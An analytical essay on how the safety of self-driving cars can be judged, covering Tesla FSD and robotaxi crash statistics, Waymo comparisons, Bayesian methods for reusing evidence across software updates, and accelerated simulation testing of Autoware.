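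Shadow mode requires less foresight from engineers, because a driver's reaction can reveal a hazard they didn't imagine. But drivers' actions also differ from the software's for harmless reasons, such as when a driver slows down to look for a parking space. If they differed once a mile, the fleet would produce 30 billion differences a year. Engineers have to ignore nearly all of them, and the rules they use to do so can also discard signs of a real fault.

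The shadow software's choices also don't affect where the car goes, so its errors can't build up. Suppose it would let the car drift 10 centimetres towards the kerb every second. The human driver keeps the car centred, so each momentary comparison shows only a tiny difference. With the software in control, the car could be a metre off course after ten seconds.

Silent errors, in which the software is wrong and the driver doesn't object, are even harder to catch. Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* describes tests of FSD by the Belgian mobility organisation johanna.be. The car broke the speed limit in 55% of the 30 km/h zones tested, averaging 44 km/h. On one drive, it tried four times to overtake the same cyclist on a street where overtaking cyclists is illegal, and the driver stopped it each time. Those interventions would clearly signal a problem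 to Tesla, but a customer who let the car speed would send no such signal. If customers speed too, software that learns from them may learn to do the same.

According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*, NHTSA is examining reports that Tesla's robotaxis exceeded speed limits near schools, though none of the reported incidents involved a collision or an injury.

### Miles between crashes under supervision

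By early 2026, Tesla had counted 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles driven with FSD engaged in the United States and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. Tesla generally counts a collision as major if it sets off an airbag or another single-use safety device. With 830 collisions, chance would shift this rate by only about 7% either way.

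However, the figure measures the driver and the software together. Suppose that every 10,000 miles a car's software makes a mistake that would cause a major collision, and drivers catch all but one in 500 of these mistakes. The car would have a major collision every 5 million miles. A second car would have the same collision rate if its software made such a mistake every million miles and drivers caught four out of five. Without a driver, the first car would crash a hundred times as often as the second. Counts of necessary takeovers would help distinguish the two cases. California's disengagement reports tried to provide these counts for test cars, but Tesla's safety figures don't include them.

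FSD's apparent advantage over human drivers depends on which drivers it is compared with. In its November 2025 report, Tesla reported 8.9 million highway miles between major collisions for cars using FSD and 1.5 million for the average US driver, a ratio of 5.9. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, points out that Teslas driven manually with their active safety features on went 5 million miles between major collisions, which reduces the ratio to 1.8. Elluswamy's later claim of twice the distance between collisions is close to that figure.

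Most of the sixfold difference therefore has other causes. One is that Teslas are newer than the average car, but even Teslas built before 2014 went 776,000 miles between major collisions off the highway, compared with 505,000 for the average US driver. They went 54% farther without any of the newer technology, perhaps because of who drove them and where, or because Tesla counts crashes differently.

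Tesla counts its own crashes differently from those in the US average. The US average comes from a federal survey of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing, and Tesla includes every vehicle involved. A human-driven car can therefore count even if its airbags didn't deploy, while a Tesla in the same situation normally wouldn't. If half the vehicles in the US figure had no airbag deployment, counting both groups the same way would cut Tesla's advantage in half. Tesla also includes heavy-truck mileage in the US average. This makes human drivers look somewhat safer, but the effect is probably smaller.

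The federal data don't separate highways from other roads the way Tesla does, so Tesla estimated the split from crashes in its own manually driven cars. It also estimated the national rate of minor collisions from the ratio of minor to major collisions among Teslas. Neither estimate uses direct evidence about how other makes of car behave.

Separating road types is still better than using a single average. Suppose Teslas have a major collision every 5 million miles on highways and every 1.5 million elsewhere, whether FSD or a person is driving. If FSD does 64% of its driving on highways and human drivers do 40%, FSD will go 30% farther between collisions without being any safer. FSD's actual highway share was 64% in November 2025. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that the share had fallen to 58% by October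 2026 and argues that FSD's record is deteriorating. At the 2025 collision rates, that shift alone would cut the overall distance between collisions from 5.1 to about 4.8 million miles, so part of any decline may come from FSD doing less of its driving on highways.

Even on one type of road, customers can choose when to turn FSD on. Koopman cites reports that FSD switches itself off in sun glare, which leaves human drivers with some of the riskiest miles. He also suspects that Tesla leaves dangerous rural roads out of its highway category. His evidence is weaker here, because he compares Tesla's airbag crashes on highways and other roads with federal death rates on urban and rural roads.

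Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was active in the five seconds before impact. This includes many crashes in which the driver took over late, but NHTSA's crash-reporting order uses 30 seconds. The most violent crashes may also be missing from Tesla's data, because they can destroy the equipment that reports them. Koopman says he knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data. Tesla doesn't publish a separate death rate.

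Tesla calls its comparison between FSD and manual driving the most direct one, because both figures come from the same kinds of cars and sensors. The comparison would be much more persuasive if it covered the same cars on the same stretches of road, in similar weather and at similar hours, with FSD on and off. Koopman concludes that such a comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving. In June 2026, US senators wanted proof of Tesla's safety claims, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026).

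### The robotaxis with a monitor aboard

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat who could intervene. Within weeks, NHTSA contacted the company about videos of its cars driving on the wrong side of the road and braking suddenly, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*.

In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs reports nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, or 18 per million miles. The exact Poisson method used earlier for Waymo's three serious crashes gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.1 to 17.1 crashes, or about 8 to 34 per million miles.

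The mileage is also uncertain. Fortune (2026) gives a figure of about 700,000 paid miles through November. The table shows how much this uncertainty matters and adds the later counts.

| Period | Person aboard to intervene | Crashes | Approximate miles | Crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–November 2025 | Yes | 9 | 500,000 | 18 | 8–34 |
| The same, with Fortune's mileage | Yes | 9 | 700,000 | 13 | 6–24 |
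| July 2025 to mid-January 2026 | Yes | 14 | 800,000 | 18 | 10–29 |
| 22 January to September 2026 | No | 24 | 2 million | 12 | 8–18 |

Jacobs compares Tesla's 18 crashes per million miles with a human rate of one police-reported crash about every 500,000 miles, or 2 per million, and calls the difference nearly an order of magnitude. But the crashes reported to NHTSA include many minor ones. Tesla's nine included an animal hit at 27 mph and a collision with a stationary object in a parking lot. IIHS found that 22% of the crashes reported across all companies were serious enough for a police report. If the same share applied to Tesla, it would have had about two such crashes, or 4 per million miles, close to the national rate of 4.1 in Scanlon and colleagues' benchmarks.

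Two crashes are far too few to show that Tesla matched human drivers, and IIHS's share may not apply to Tesla. The monitors may also have prevented other crashes. Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars, argued that a crash every 55,000 miles with a monitor aboard meant the cars weren't ready to be robotaxis. The monitor's presence is a good reason for caution, but the crash count doesn't show that the cars were ten times worse than human drivers.

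### Driverless miles

Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. In July, it claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The driverless cars had already had at least six crashes by then, according to Motorhead's count of NHTSA's reports. None of the crashes may have been serious, but outsiders can't count "notable" incidents.

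Tesla's unsupervised Robotaxi mileage passed one million by 3 September, according to *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026), and reached nearly two million by the end of that month. The driverless crash rate per mile appears to have halved, with nine crashes in roughly the first 450,000 miles and 15 in the next 1.5 million. With so few crashes the fall could be chance, but there is no sign of a rise. Motorhead treats the 15 crashes in August and September as a worrying surge, but mileage was rising even faster.

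The driverless crash rate of 12 per million miles falls between Scanlon and colleagues' two estimates for human drivers' minor crashes, 8.9 and 19.8. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* gives a median speed of 1 mph before impact across all of Tesla's 43 robotaxi crashes, with or without a monitor, and none happened on a highway.

Tesla's argument is stronger on injuries. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* summarises the company's report on 3.1 million driverless miles through 18 October. By Tesla's count, its cars injured no one and had no airbag deployments. The company estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes and 4.1 airbag crashes over that distance. If Tesla's cars were no safer than human drivers, the chance of no airbag crashes would have been less than 2%.

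Tesla's injury count covers only collisions in which the robotaxi made first contact, so it left out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and the SUV's occupant went to hospital. Tesla's estimate for human drivers works out at 2.9 injury crashes per million miles, close to Waymo's benchmark of 3.25 for Austin, which includes crashes regardless of fault. If Tesla's estimate also does, the excluded crash belongs in its count. Tesla would then have one crash against the 9.1 expected from human drivers, which is still a reduction of 89%, but the interval runs from 39% to almost 100%. Tesla would also need to show that its human estimate fits the slow streets and parking lots where its cars spend much of their time.

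Over the same distance, Tesla expects human drivers to hit only 0.52 pedestrians or cyclists. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have had a 59% chance of hitting none, so Tesla's zero is almost no evidence about how safe its cars are around pedestrians and cyclists.

### What remains undisclosed

On 2 December 2026, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla didn't make clear whether this includes supervised miles. Tesla's counter of driverless miles stood at 3.6 million on 25 October and had risen by about half a million in the previous week. At that pace, it would have reached 6.5 million by the announcement. The fleet was growing, but its weekly mileage would have had to average more than twice that to reach 10 million. Some of the 10 million miles may therefore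 have been driven with a monitor or safety driver aboard.

Unlike Waymo's remote assistants, Tesla's remote operators can steer the car, so a human may have driven some of the miles counted as driverless. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes one operator who drove a car up a kerb into a metal fence in July 2025, and another who hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph in January 2026. Tesla had previously redacted such descriptions. Motorhead now counts five crashes that happened while an operator was driving remotely, and in four of them the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. Tesla includes these crashes in its safety report but doesn't give the number of miles its operators drove, so readers can't tell how often the software needs them.

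Tesla's Cybercab is a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, but Tesla also tests versions with steering wheels and human drivers. Four of these test cars crashed in September 2026, one at 53 mph in Philadelphia, and two of the crashes caused injuries. Tesla reported all four as Level 2 crashes and redacted the descriptions. NHTSA's order classifies a prototype by the level of automation it is meant to reach, so the Level 2 label is hard to justify unless Tesla was testing its customer software. Tesla's driverless safety report doesn't cover these crashes or the miles these cars drove.

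American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. In September, soon after the Cybercab began carrying passengers in Austin, NHTSA started reviewing the process and data Tesla had used to certify it, according to *Tesla's Cybercab is under federal investigation almost immediately after hitting the streets* (Holt, 2026). The agency also told reporters that it was evaluating the rollout, according to *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026).

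### Can driver assistance grow into driverless operation?

Tesla has long told customers that software updates would eventually let their cars drive themselves. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) used the term "false summit" for the strategy of improving a driver-assistance system until it no longer needs a driver. Waymo argues that a driverless car needs a purpose-built system, closed-course tests and experience without a human aboard, because people can unconsciously smooth over situations that the software would handle badly. Lambert (2026) reads this as an attack on Tesla in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, though Waymo didn't name the company.

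Tesla and Waymo disagree partly about sensors. FSD relies on cameras, while Waymo adds lidar, radar and detailed maps. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts that cameras alone could roughly match human driving, but argues in TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems* that their safety gains level off too early for a driverless service. Waymo also doesn't trust a single network to turn images directly into steering, and uses a separate system to check each planned path against physical limits and traffic law. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and a car can't just start over after a mistake.

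In Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock’s 3-Week Rally Faces A Test*, Pierre Ferragu, an analyst who recommends buying Tesla shares, says Waymo contradicts itself by offering its mileage as proof of safety while insisting that statistics can't make an opaque system trustworthy. But Waymo can consistently want both crash statistics and an independent check on the car's plans. The statistics measure failures common enough to have happened, and the check may stop some that haven't happened yet. Ferragu is right that Waymo's record doesn't prove lidar necessary, since it comes from one combination of sensors, maps and software.

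Waymo, like Tesla, started with humans supervising, and its cars drove millions of miles that way before they carried passengers without a safety driver. Tesla is betting that software built for customers who watch the road can also supply most of what a driverless car needs. Its cars have driven more than three million miles with nobody aboard to intervene, which shows that the move to driverless operation is possible, at least on slow urban roads with remote drivers available. *Understanding Robots* treats the rapid expansion as a credible signal that Tesla believes its technology is safe enough, but Cruise presumably believed the same about its own technology in the summer of 2023.

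Neither company's record shows how far Tesla's approach can go. Tesla can learn from a customer's car on an icy road in Minnesota what a robotaxi would encounter there, and even how often. But if the customer takes over before the car slides, engineers still have to work out whether the software would have recovered without help.

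## Carrying safety evidence across software updates and new cities

After a company retrains a car's perception network or sends the car to a new city, its earlier miles come from a different system or different roads. The company can count those miles in full only by assuming that nothing important changed, but a fleet with frequent updates can never finish a long test if it discards them each time. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) write in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. They think this is too strict, because small changes rarely make a system drastically less reliable. The old record is therefore still relevant, though less so than before the change, and it's hard to say by how much.

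Their answer uses Bayesian inference. An assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the car's possible failure rates, and updates it with test results. Few people can justify a whole distribution, and when deaths are this rare, its exact shape can decide the result. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its engineering goal. Of all the priors that fit this belief, the assessor must use the one that gives the least favourable result. The method goes back to *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues.

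### The two-point result

The main example in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* uses a goal (ε) of about one death per 10 billion miles, a hundredth of the human rate (p) that RAND used. The company wants to make the weaker claim that its car is at least as safe as human drivers. The assessor's confidence that the car meets the goal is θ.

If the car drives n miles without a death, the least favourable prior has only two points. It puts all of θ on a car that only just meets the goal, because a better car would gain more from a clean record. It puts the remaining doubt on a car just worse than human drivers, because a more dangerous car would be less likely to get through the test. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the claim is true are then

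(θ / (1 − θ)) × ((1 − ε) / (1 − p))ⁿ

For a required confidence c, the distance is very nearly

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

A prior confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the miles driven without a death must multiply the odds by 2.11. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2.11 (0.747) by p − ε (0.0000000108) gives a distance of 69 million miles. A car that just meets the goal has a 99% chance of driving that far without a death, which is 2.11 times the 47% chance for a car just worse than human drivers.

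With 50% prior confidence, the odds start even and must grow 19-fold. That takes 273 million miles, close to RAND's 275 million. The table gives other starting points.

| Prior confidence in the goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The last row shows how much the required mileage depends on the prior. Someone who is 95% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers doesn't need any road miles to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stronger than the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below it.

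### Where 90% confidence could come from

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* suggests using simulation, and simple safety monitors, built without machine learning, that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The assessor would take the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to have no dangerous faults, and lower it somewhat for caution.

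That evidence is thin for city driving. No driverless fleet has driven far enough to demonstrate a rate of one death per 10 billion miles, so there are no comparable successes to count. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, doubt that monitors solve the problem. A monitor may miss subtle hazards, and its effectiveness depends on the mistakes made by the car it monitors, so engineers can't measure it separately and reuse the result.

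But a company could choose a less ambitious goal. If it were already 90% confident that the car has a tenth of the human death rate, it would need 76 million clean miles, barely more than before. If it were 90% confident in half the human rate, it would need 137 million. How confident the company is matters more than how ambitious the goal is, and confidence in a modest improvement is easier to defend.

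Where evidence doesn't settle the figure, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) recommends structured interviews with experts, a method also used in nuclear risk assessment. If several figures remain defensible, the assessor should check whether the choice among them changes the conclusion. Here it does, because going from 90% to 80% doubles the required distance.

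### What one death does

If the car drives its 69 million miles and then kills someone, the guaranteed confidence falls from 95% to about two in a million.

The fall is so steep because a death changes the least favourable prior, which now puts the 90% on the safest car the assessor considers possible. In the 2020 paper, that car causes one death per million billion miles, a floor meant to allow for events such as a tyre bursting on a highway. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so the death is overwhelming evidence that the car being tested is not that safe.

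The car would need about 1.56 billion miles in total, with no further deaths, to get back to 95% confidence. The exact classical test that allows one death requires 435 million miles. The larger figure depends on the floor, which nobody can measure precisely. Raising the floor a thousandfold cuts the total to about 920 million miles, and with no floor the confidence would never recover. The result is therefore useful as a guaranteed minimum but is a poor best estimate of how safe the car is.

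After a failure, a company would normally investigate, repair the software and restart the count. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that restarting can be less cautious than keeping the old record. In one example, software must act on separate occasions, and an assessor starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely. To be 99% sure that the software will handle the next 46 occasions, the assessor needs 4,602 successes in a row. If it fails once and the assessor keeps the record, assuming that the repair changed nothing, the total rises to 9,229. Restarting always takes fewer occasions in total, because the assessor then assumes that the repair worked.

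The full prior in that example is itself generous. If the assessor keeps the same chances but states them only for three ranges of the failure probability, the requirement with no failures can rise from 4,602 to 46,861.

### A cautious prior for the wrong question

The least favourable prior also depends on whether an assessor wants the car's expected death rate or the probability that the car is safer than human drivers.

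Suppose an assessor starts with 90% confidence that the car meets the original goal, and the car then drives 10 million clean miles. The prior that gives the worst expected rate after those miles assigns the remaining 10% probability to a car nearly ten times as deadly as human drivers. That car would have had only a 35% chance of a clean record, so its probability falls to about 4%. If the assessor reuses this prior to judge whether the car is at least as safe as human drivers, the result is 96% confidence, which appears to be enough to end the test.

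The right prior for that question puts the doubt on a car barely worse than human drivers. Such a car had a 90% chance of a clean record, so the confidence is only 91%, and the car being tested still has 59 million miles to go. The earlier assumption, which looks pessimistic, made the test one-seventh of the length needed.

### When the software or the city changes

For an update, the assessor adds a second belief, which is the confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. The least favourable prior now has three points. In one, both versions just meet the goal. In another, both are slightly worse than human drivers. In the third, the old version was almost perfect and the new one is slightly worse than human drivers. The same mathematics covers a move to another city.

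The table applies this to the earlier example, with 90% confidence that the old version met its goal. All distances are without a death.

| Confidence that the update is no worse | New miles needed with no earlier record | New miles needed after 69 million earlier miles | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69 million | 0 | 69 million |
| 99% | 79 million | 19 million | 60 million |
| 95% | 112 million | 72 million | 40 million |
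| 80% | 194 million | 177 million | 17 million |

The old miles count in full only if the assessor is certain that the update did no harm. Anyone who uses Waymo's pooled record to predict the safety of its latest release assumes this about every update. If the assessor is only 80% confident of it, the old miles count for about a quarter of their number. The new version then needs far more driving than the old one did, because the assessor had direct grounds for 90% confidence that the old version met its goal and has only a weaker, second-hand belief about the new one.

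More driving before the update doesn't solve this. At 80% confidence, the requirement never falls below about 160 million miles, however long the earlier record is, and it starts to rise again once that record passes about 360 million miles. It rises because a very long clean record makes it more plausible that the old version was almost perfect, and under the least favourable prior, that is the case in which the new version is bad.

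Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, traced the paradox to the wording of the belief. "Systems like B are usually safer than systems like A" allows for A being an unusually safe example of its kind. They replaced it with a stronger statement, that B is probably no worse than A, however safe A is. Good experience with A then always helps, and as it accumulates, the guaranteed confidence in B approaches φ, even before B has driven anywhere.

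The stronger statement suits some changes better than others. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor, after which the system should fail only in situations where it failed before. Fixing known faults can also qualify, though fixes sometimes introduce new ones. The statement is harder to defend for retraining a network, which can change behaviour unrelated to the reason for retraining. Waymo's August 2025 release, for example, introduced the school-bus fault.

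A company could try to base φ on its history of updates. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of updates do harm, it would need about 300 in a row without a harmful one (3 divided by the 1% rate), which would take nearly six years at one update a week. It would also have to detect every harmful update.

The safety argument for a new city depends on its mix of driving conditions. If the car fails more often on dense streets than on wide roads, it should be safer in a city with fewer dense streets, as long as both failure rates stay the same and the city has no third kind of road. Winter in Denver could change the failure rates and add a third kind of road, such as one covered in snow.

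### Expanding on limited evidence

Bishop and colleagues suggest a more modest claim than a proven death rate for the early stages of deployment. A company estimates the chance of no accident over a limited number of future miles, operates up to that limit, and uses the clean record to justify the next one. The limit is in miles, so a growing fleet reaches it sooner. If the evidence supports another 50 million miles, a fleet driving 4 million a week has about 12 weeks, and one twice that size has about six.

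Koopman objects in *SCSC Talk* (2022) that such schemes expose other road users to undue risk, and that releasing updates in phases has the same problem. A short clean record is weak evidence, since a car ten times as deadly as human drivers would have a 58% chance of covering its first 5 million miles without killing anyone. Koopman would rather have companies build confidence step by step in the safety case than in the mileage. To use Bishop and colleagues' calculation, a company must at least state how much risk it is accepting, but the result still depends on the company's initial confidence.

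### From winter to summer

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) applies the method to a car that stays in the same city with the same software while the seasons change. It counts driving scenarios instead of miles. For each season, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because adverse scenarios make up 9% of driving in summer and 14% in winter. The claim is that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000.

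After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the reported guaranteed confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. Those 1,000 winter scenarios can replace an estimated 120 summer ones.

These confidence figures appear to be too high for guaranteed minimums. Consider a prior with four cases:

- a 70% chance that the car fails once in 10,000 scenarios in both seasons
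- a 10% chance that it never fails in winter but fails just over once in 1,000 in summer
- a 10% chance that it fails just over once in 1,000 in both
- a 10% chance that it always fails in winter but only once in 10,000 in summer

The last case is absurd, but the stated beliefs allow it. This prior meets every condition in the paper and gives 82.7% without the winter evidence and 84.7% with it, so the true minimums can't be higher than these figures. The estimate of 120 scenarios needs rechecking too. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe the benefit of winter evidence as levelling off, but with 10,000 winter scenarios this prior gives only 76%. Their belief about summer is the weaker kind that produced the paradox in 2022.

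The weather is also not a good enough argument for the 90%. If the car fails ten times as often in adverse scenarios as in ordinary ones, the drop in adverse scenarios from 14% to 9% cuts its overall failure rate by about a fifth. But if ordinary summer scenarios are also twice as dangerous as ordinary winter ones, perhaps because more children and cyclists are out, the overall rate rises by about a fifth.

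### When the log leaves out the kind of failure

Salako and Muhammad's study of operational data, the other paper of August 2026, concerns software that decides whether to allow a car's planned action or intervene. The software can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. A coarse log records that the software failed but not which of these two failures occurred.

Their example uses the same numbers as before, with decisions in place of miles. The assessor is 90% confident that the software fails at most about once in 10 billion decisions and wants 95% confidence in a weaker limit. As long as nothing has failed, the coarse log supports exactly the same claims as a detailed one.

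Suppose the software makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. An assessor with the coarse log can regain 95% confidence after roughly 10 billion more correct decisions, while an assessor whose log identifies the failure needs about 10 trillion.

The reason is that almost all of good software's rare mistakes might be of one kind. If good software might occasionally intervene needlessly but almost never miss a danger, a single missed danger is strong evidence that the software isn't good. In the coarse log, a missed danger looks the same as a needless intervention. If the assessor can't rule out that good software *never* misses a danger, one miss reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no amount of later success restores it.

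An assessor can therefore use the most cautious method available on a coarse log and still be too optimistic. For old logs, Salako and Muhammad suggest calculating the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest. With two unlabelled failures, the possible combinations are two misses, two needless interventions, or one of each. For new logs, it's better to record the type, though when the software intervenes, engineers may have to simulate what would have happened if it hadn't, as they do after a safety driver takes over.

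The calculation also treats decisions as independent. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for some doubt about independence, the guaranteed confidence rose at first as clean decisions accumulated, then fell towards zero. A very long clean run could mean that the software is good, or that conditions stayed easy. Their results also apply only between significant updates or changes of surroundings. A company that retrains the software every month can use only one month of decisions, unless it can also justify believing that each new version is no worse than the last.

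## Simulation and accelerated testing at the University of Michigan and Waymo

A company that updates its software every month has little time to collect road evidence about each version. In a simulator, it can run hundreds of copies of a new version at once without endangering anyone. But if dangerous events are as rare in the simulator as on the road, a good car will still crash very rarely, and measuring its crash rate will take as many miles as it would on the road. Researchers at the University of Michigan shorten the test by making dangerous events common and correcting the results for this afterwards. Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes from police records and simulated them with its own software in place of one of the drivers.

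### Importance sampling

The Michigan method uses a statistical technique called importance sampling. Testers run the car in traffic where dangerous events are common, then give each crash a weight:

weight = probability of these events in real traffic / probability of these events in the test

They add up the weights of all the crashes and divide by the miles driven.

If a car fails once in a million miles, testers need about 100 failures, or 100 million ordinary miles, to measure that rate with a standard error of 10%. If they make every failure 10,000 times more common, the car fails about once every 100 miles, and they get 100 failures in 10,000 miles. They then weight each failure by 1/10,000, for a total of 0.01. Dividing that total by 10,000 miles gives one failure per million miles, the true rate.

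The reduction in test miles is this large only if the weights are nearly constant. Suppose half the car's failures happen when another car cuts in, and half when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. The testers make cut-in failures 20,000 times more common but overlook the pedestrian failures, which stay as rare as in real traffic. In 10,000 miles, they see about 100 cut-in failures, each with a weight of 1/20,000, and there is a 99.5% chance that they see no pedestrian failures. Their estimate is then about 0.5 failures per million miles, which is half the true rate, with an apparent standard error of only 10%.

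A pedestrian failure occurs in roughly one test in 200, and its weight of 1 raises the estimate to about 100 per million miles. The average over many such tests is correct, but almost every individual test gives a wrong estimate. Reducing the true standard error to 10% would take 50 million miles, half as many as without acceleration. If the testers had left pedestrians out completely, the estimate would stay at 0.5 however long the test ran.

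Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, explain how the Michigan group calculates its weights. At each moment, the simulator divides the probability of the surrounding vehicles' actions in natural driving by their probability in the test. The weight of a whole drive is the product of these ratios, so small distortions compound quickly. If each drive had 100 altered moments, each with a ratio of either 0.8 or 1.25, the weights would often differ between drives by a factor of ten or more, and a few crashes would dominate the estimate.

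The group limits this problem by altering one vehicle at a time. For each nearby vehicle, the simulator multiplies the natural probability of every possible manoeuvre by that manoeuvre's chance of causing a crash, then adds the results. The vehicle with the highest total makes dangerous manoeuvres more often than it naturally would, while the others drive normally.

To estimate the chance of a crash, the simulator uses a model of a human driver in place of the car being tested. If the car's software fails in a situation that people handle easily, the simulator doesn't make that situation more common, so the failure stays rare. Liu and colleagues say they guard against such errors by mixing in natural behaviour. But they describe the mixture as a weighted average with a weight of 3,000. A weight in an average can't exceed 1, so readers can't tell how strong this protection is.

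In a 2023 study, the group trained the surrounding vehicles by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The researchers called their version "dense" because they removed the uneventful moments from the training data, leaving those that could lead to a crash. In 2024, Liu and Feng described the difficulty as the "curse of rarity". The shortage of dangerous events makes it hard to measure a car's safety and to build a simulator in which crashes happen as they do in reality. For their 2026 assessment, the researchers used a method they had published in 2021.

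### The Michigan assessment of Autoware

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system that many researchers use. They note that it may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's. The tests covered city driving at up to 30 mph, in daylight and without rain.

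The first part resembles a driving-licence test and covers 14 skills. For each skill, the researchers generated 33 to 99 cases and graded them by how hard the car would have to brake, compared with human drivers in recorded traffic. They left out cases that needed almost no reaction and cases in which no human driver could have avoided a collision. They ran each case three times, and the car failed the skill if it collided in any run.

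Autoware passed six of the 14 skills. It followed another car and handled vehicles cutting in, vehicles drifting over from a lane going the same way, people on crosswalks, a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane, and traffic lights. The table shows the eight it failed.

| Skill | Cases | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to someone crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
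| Responding to an oncoming vehicle that drifts into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Responding to a vehicle turning left across its path | 99 | 56% |
| Responding to a vehicle entering a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32% |
| Entering a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Responding to a vehicle turning right | 72 | 3% |
| Turning left without a protected signal | 91 | 3% |

The researchers chose more of the difficult cases, so these percentages aren't street crash rates. A car could also pass without driving well. Autoware braked or slowed more than necessary for 81% of the vehicles that cut in, which could cause a driver behind to hit it.

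The researchers' 95% confidence in a pass depends on the assumption that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. They treat this assumption as certain in their example of a vehicle cutting in, although their own second test gives a reason to doubt it.

In that test, Autoware drove laps of a simulated version of Mcity, the university's test track, which has three roundabouts and six junctions with traffic lights. The other vehicles behaved differently on every lap. After about 3,500 laps, the researchers estimated that Autoware would crash 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3 crashes per million miles in Michigan's crash records.

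The real gap may be smaller, because the simulator counts impacts below 5 mph, and crash records usually omit many of those. But Autoware's rate would still be about 150 times Scanlon and colleagues' higher estimate for human drivers, which includes minor crashes and comes to 19.8 per million miles.

This car crashes too often to be a hard test of importance sampling. At one crash every 330 miles, ordinary simulation would record 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. Importance sampling would save far more simulated miles with a car that crashes once in a million miles, but the estimate would also depend much more on the weights.

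The laps also revealed problems that the researchers hadn't been looking for. On a small roundabout, another vehicle moved slightly into the Autoware car's path. The Autoware car planned a way around it, but a software error left it stuck. The error occurred only when the two vehicles were in a particular position relative to each other, so a car could pass one roundabout case and fail another that looked almost the same. Autoware's developers fixed the error after the researchers reported it.

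In another case, Autoware had the right of way and didn't slow for aggressive drivers until they had entered its lane, which led to several crashes. It also stopped in the middle of a junction on a green light because it predicted that a car on the cross street would run a red light. The prediction software ignored traffic lights, a limitation that the Autoware manual already mentioned. The stuck car and the stop at the green light wouldn't appear in a crash rate unless somebody hit the stationary car.

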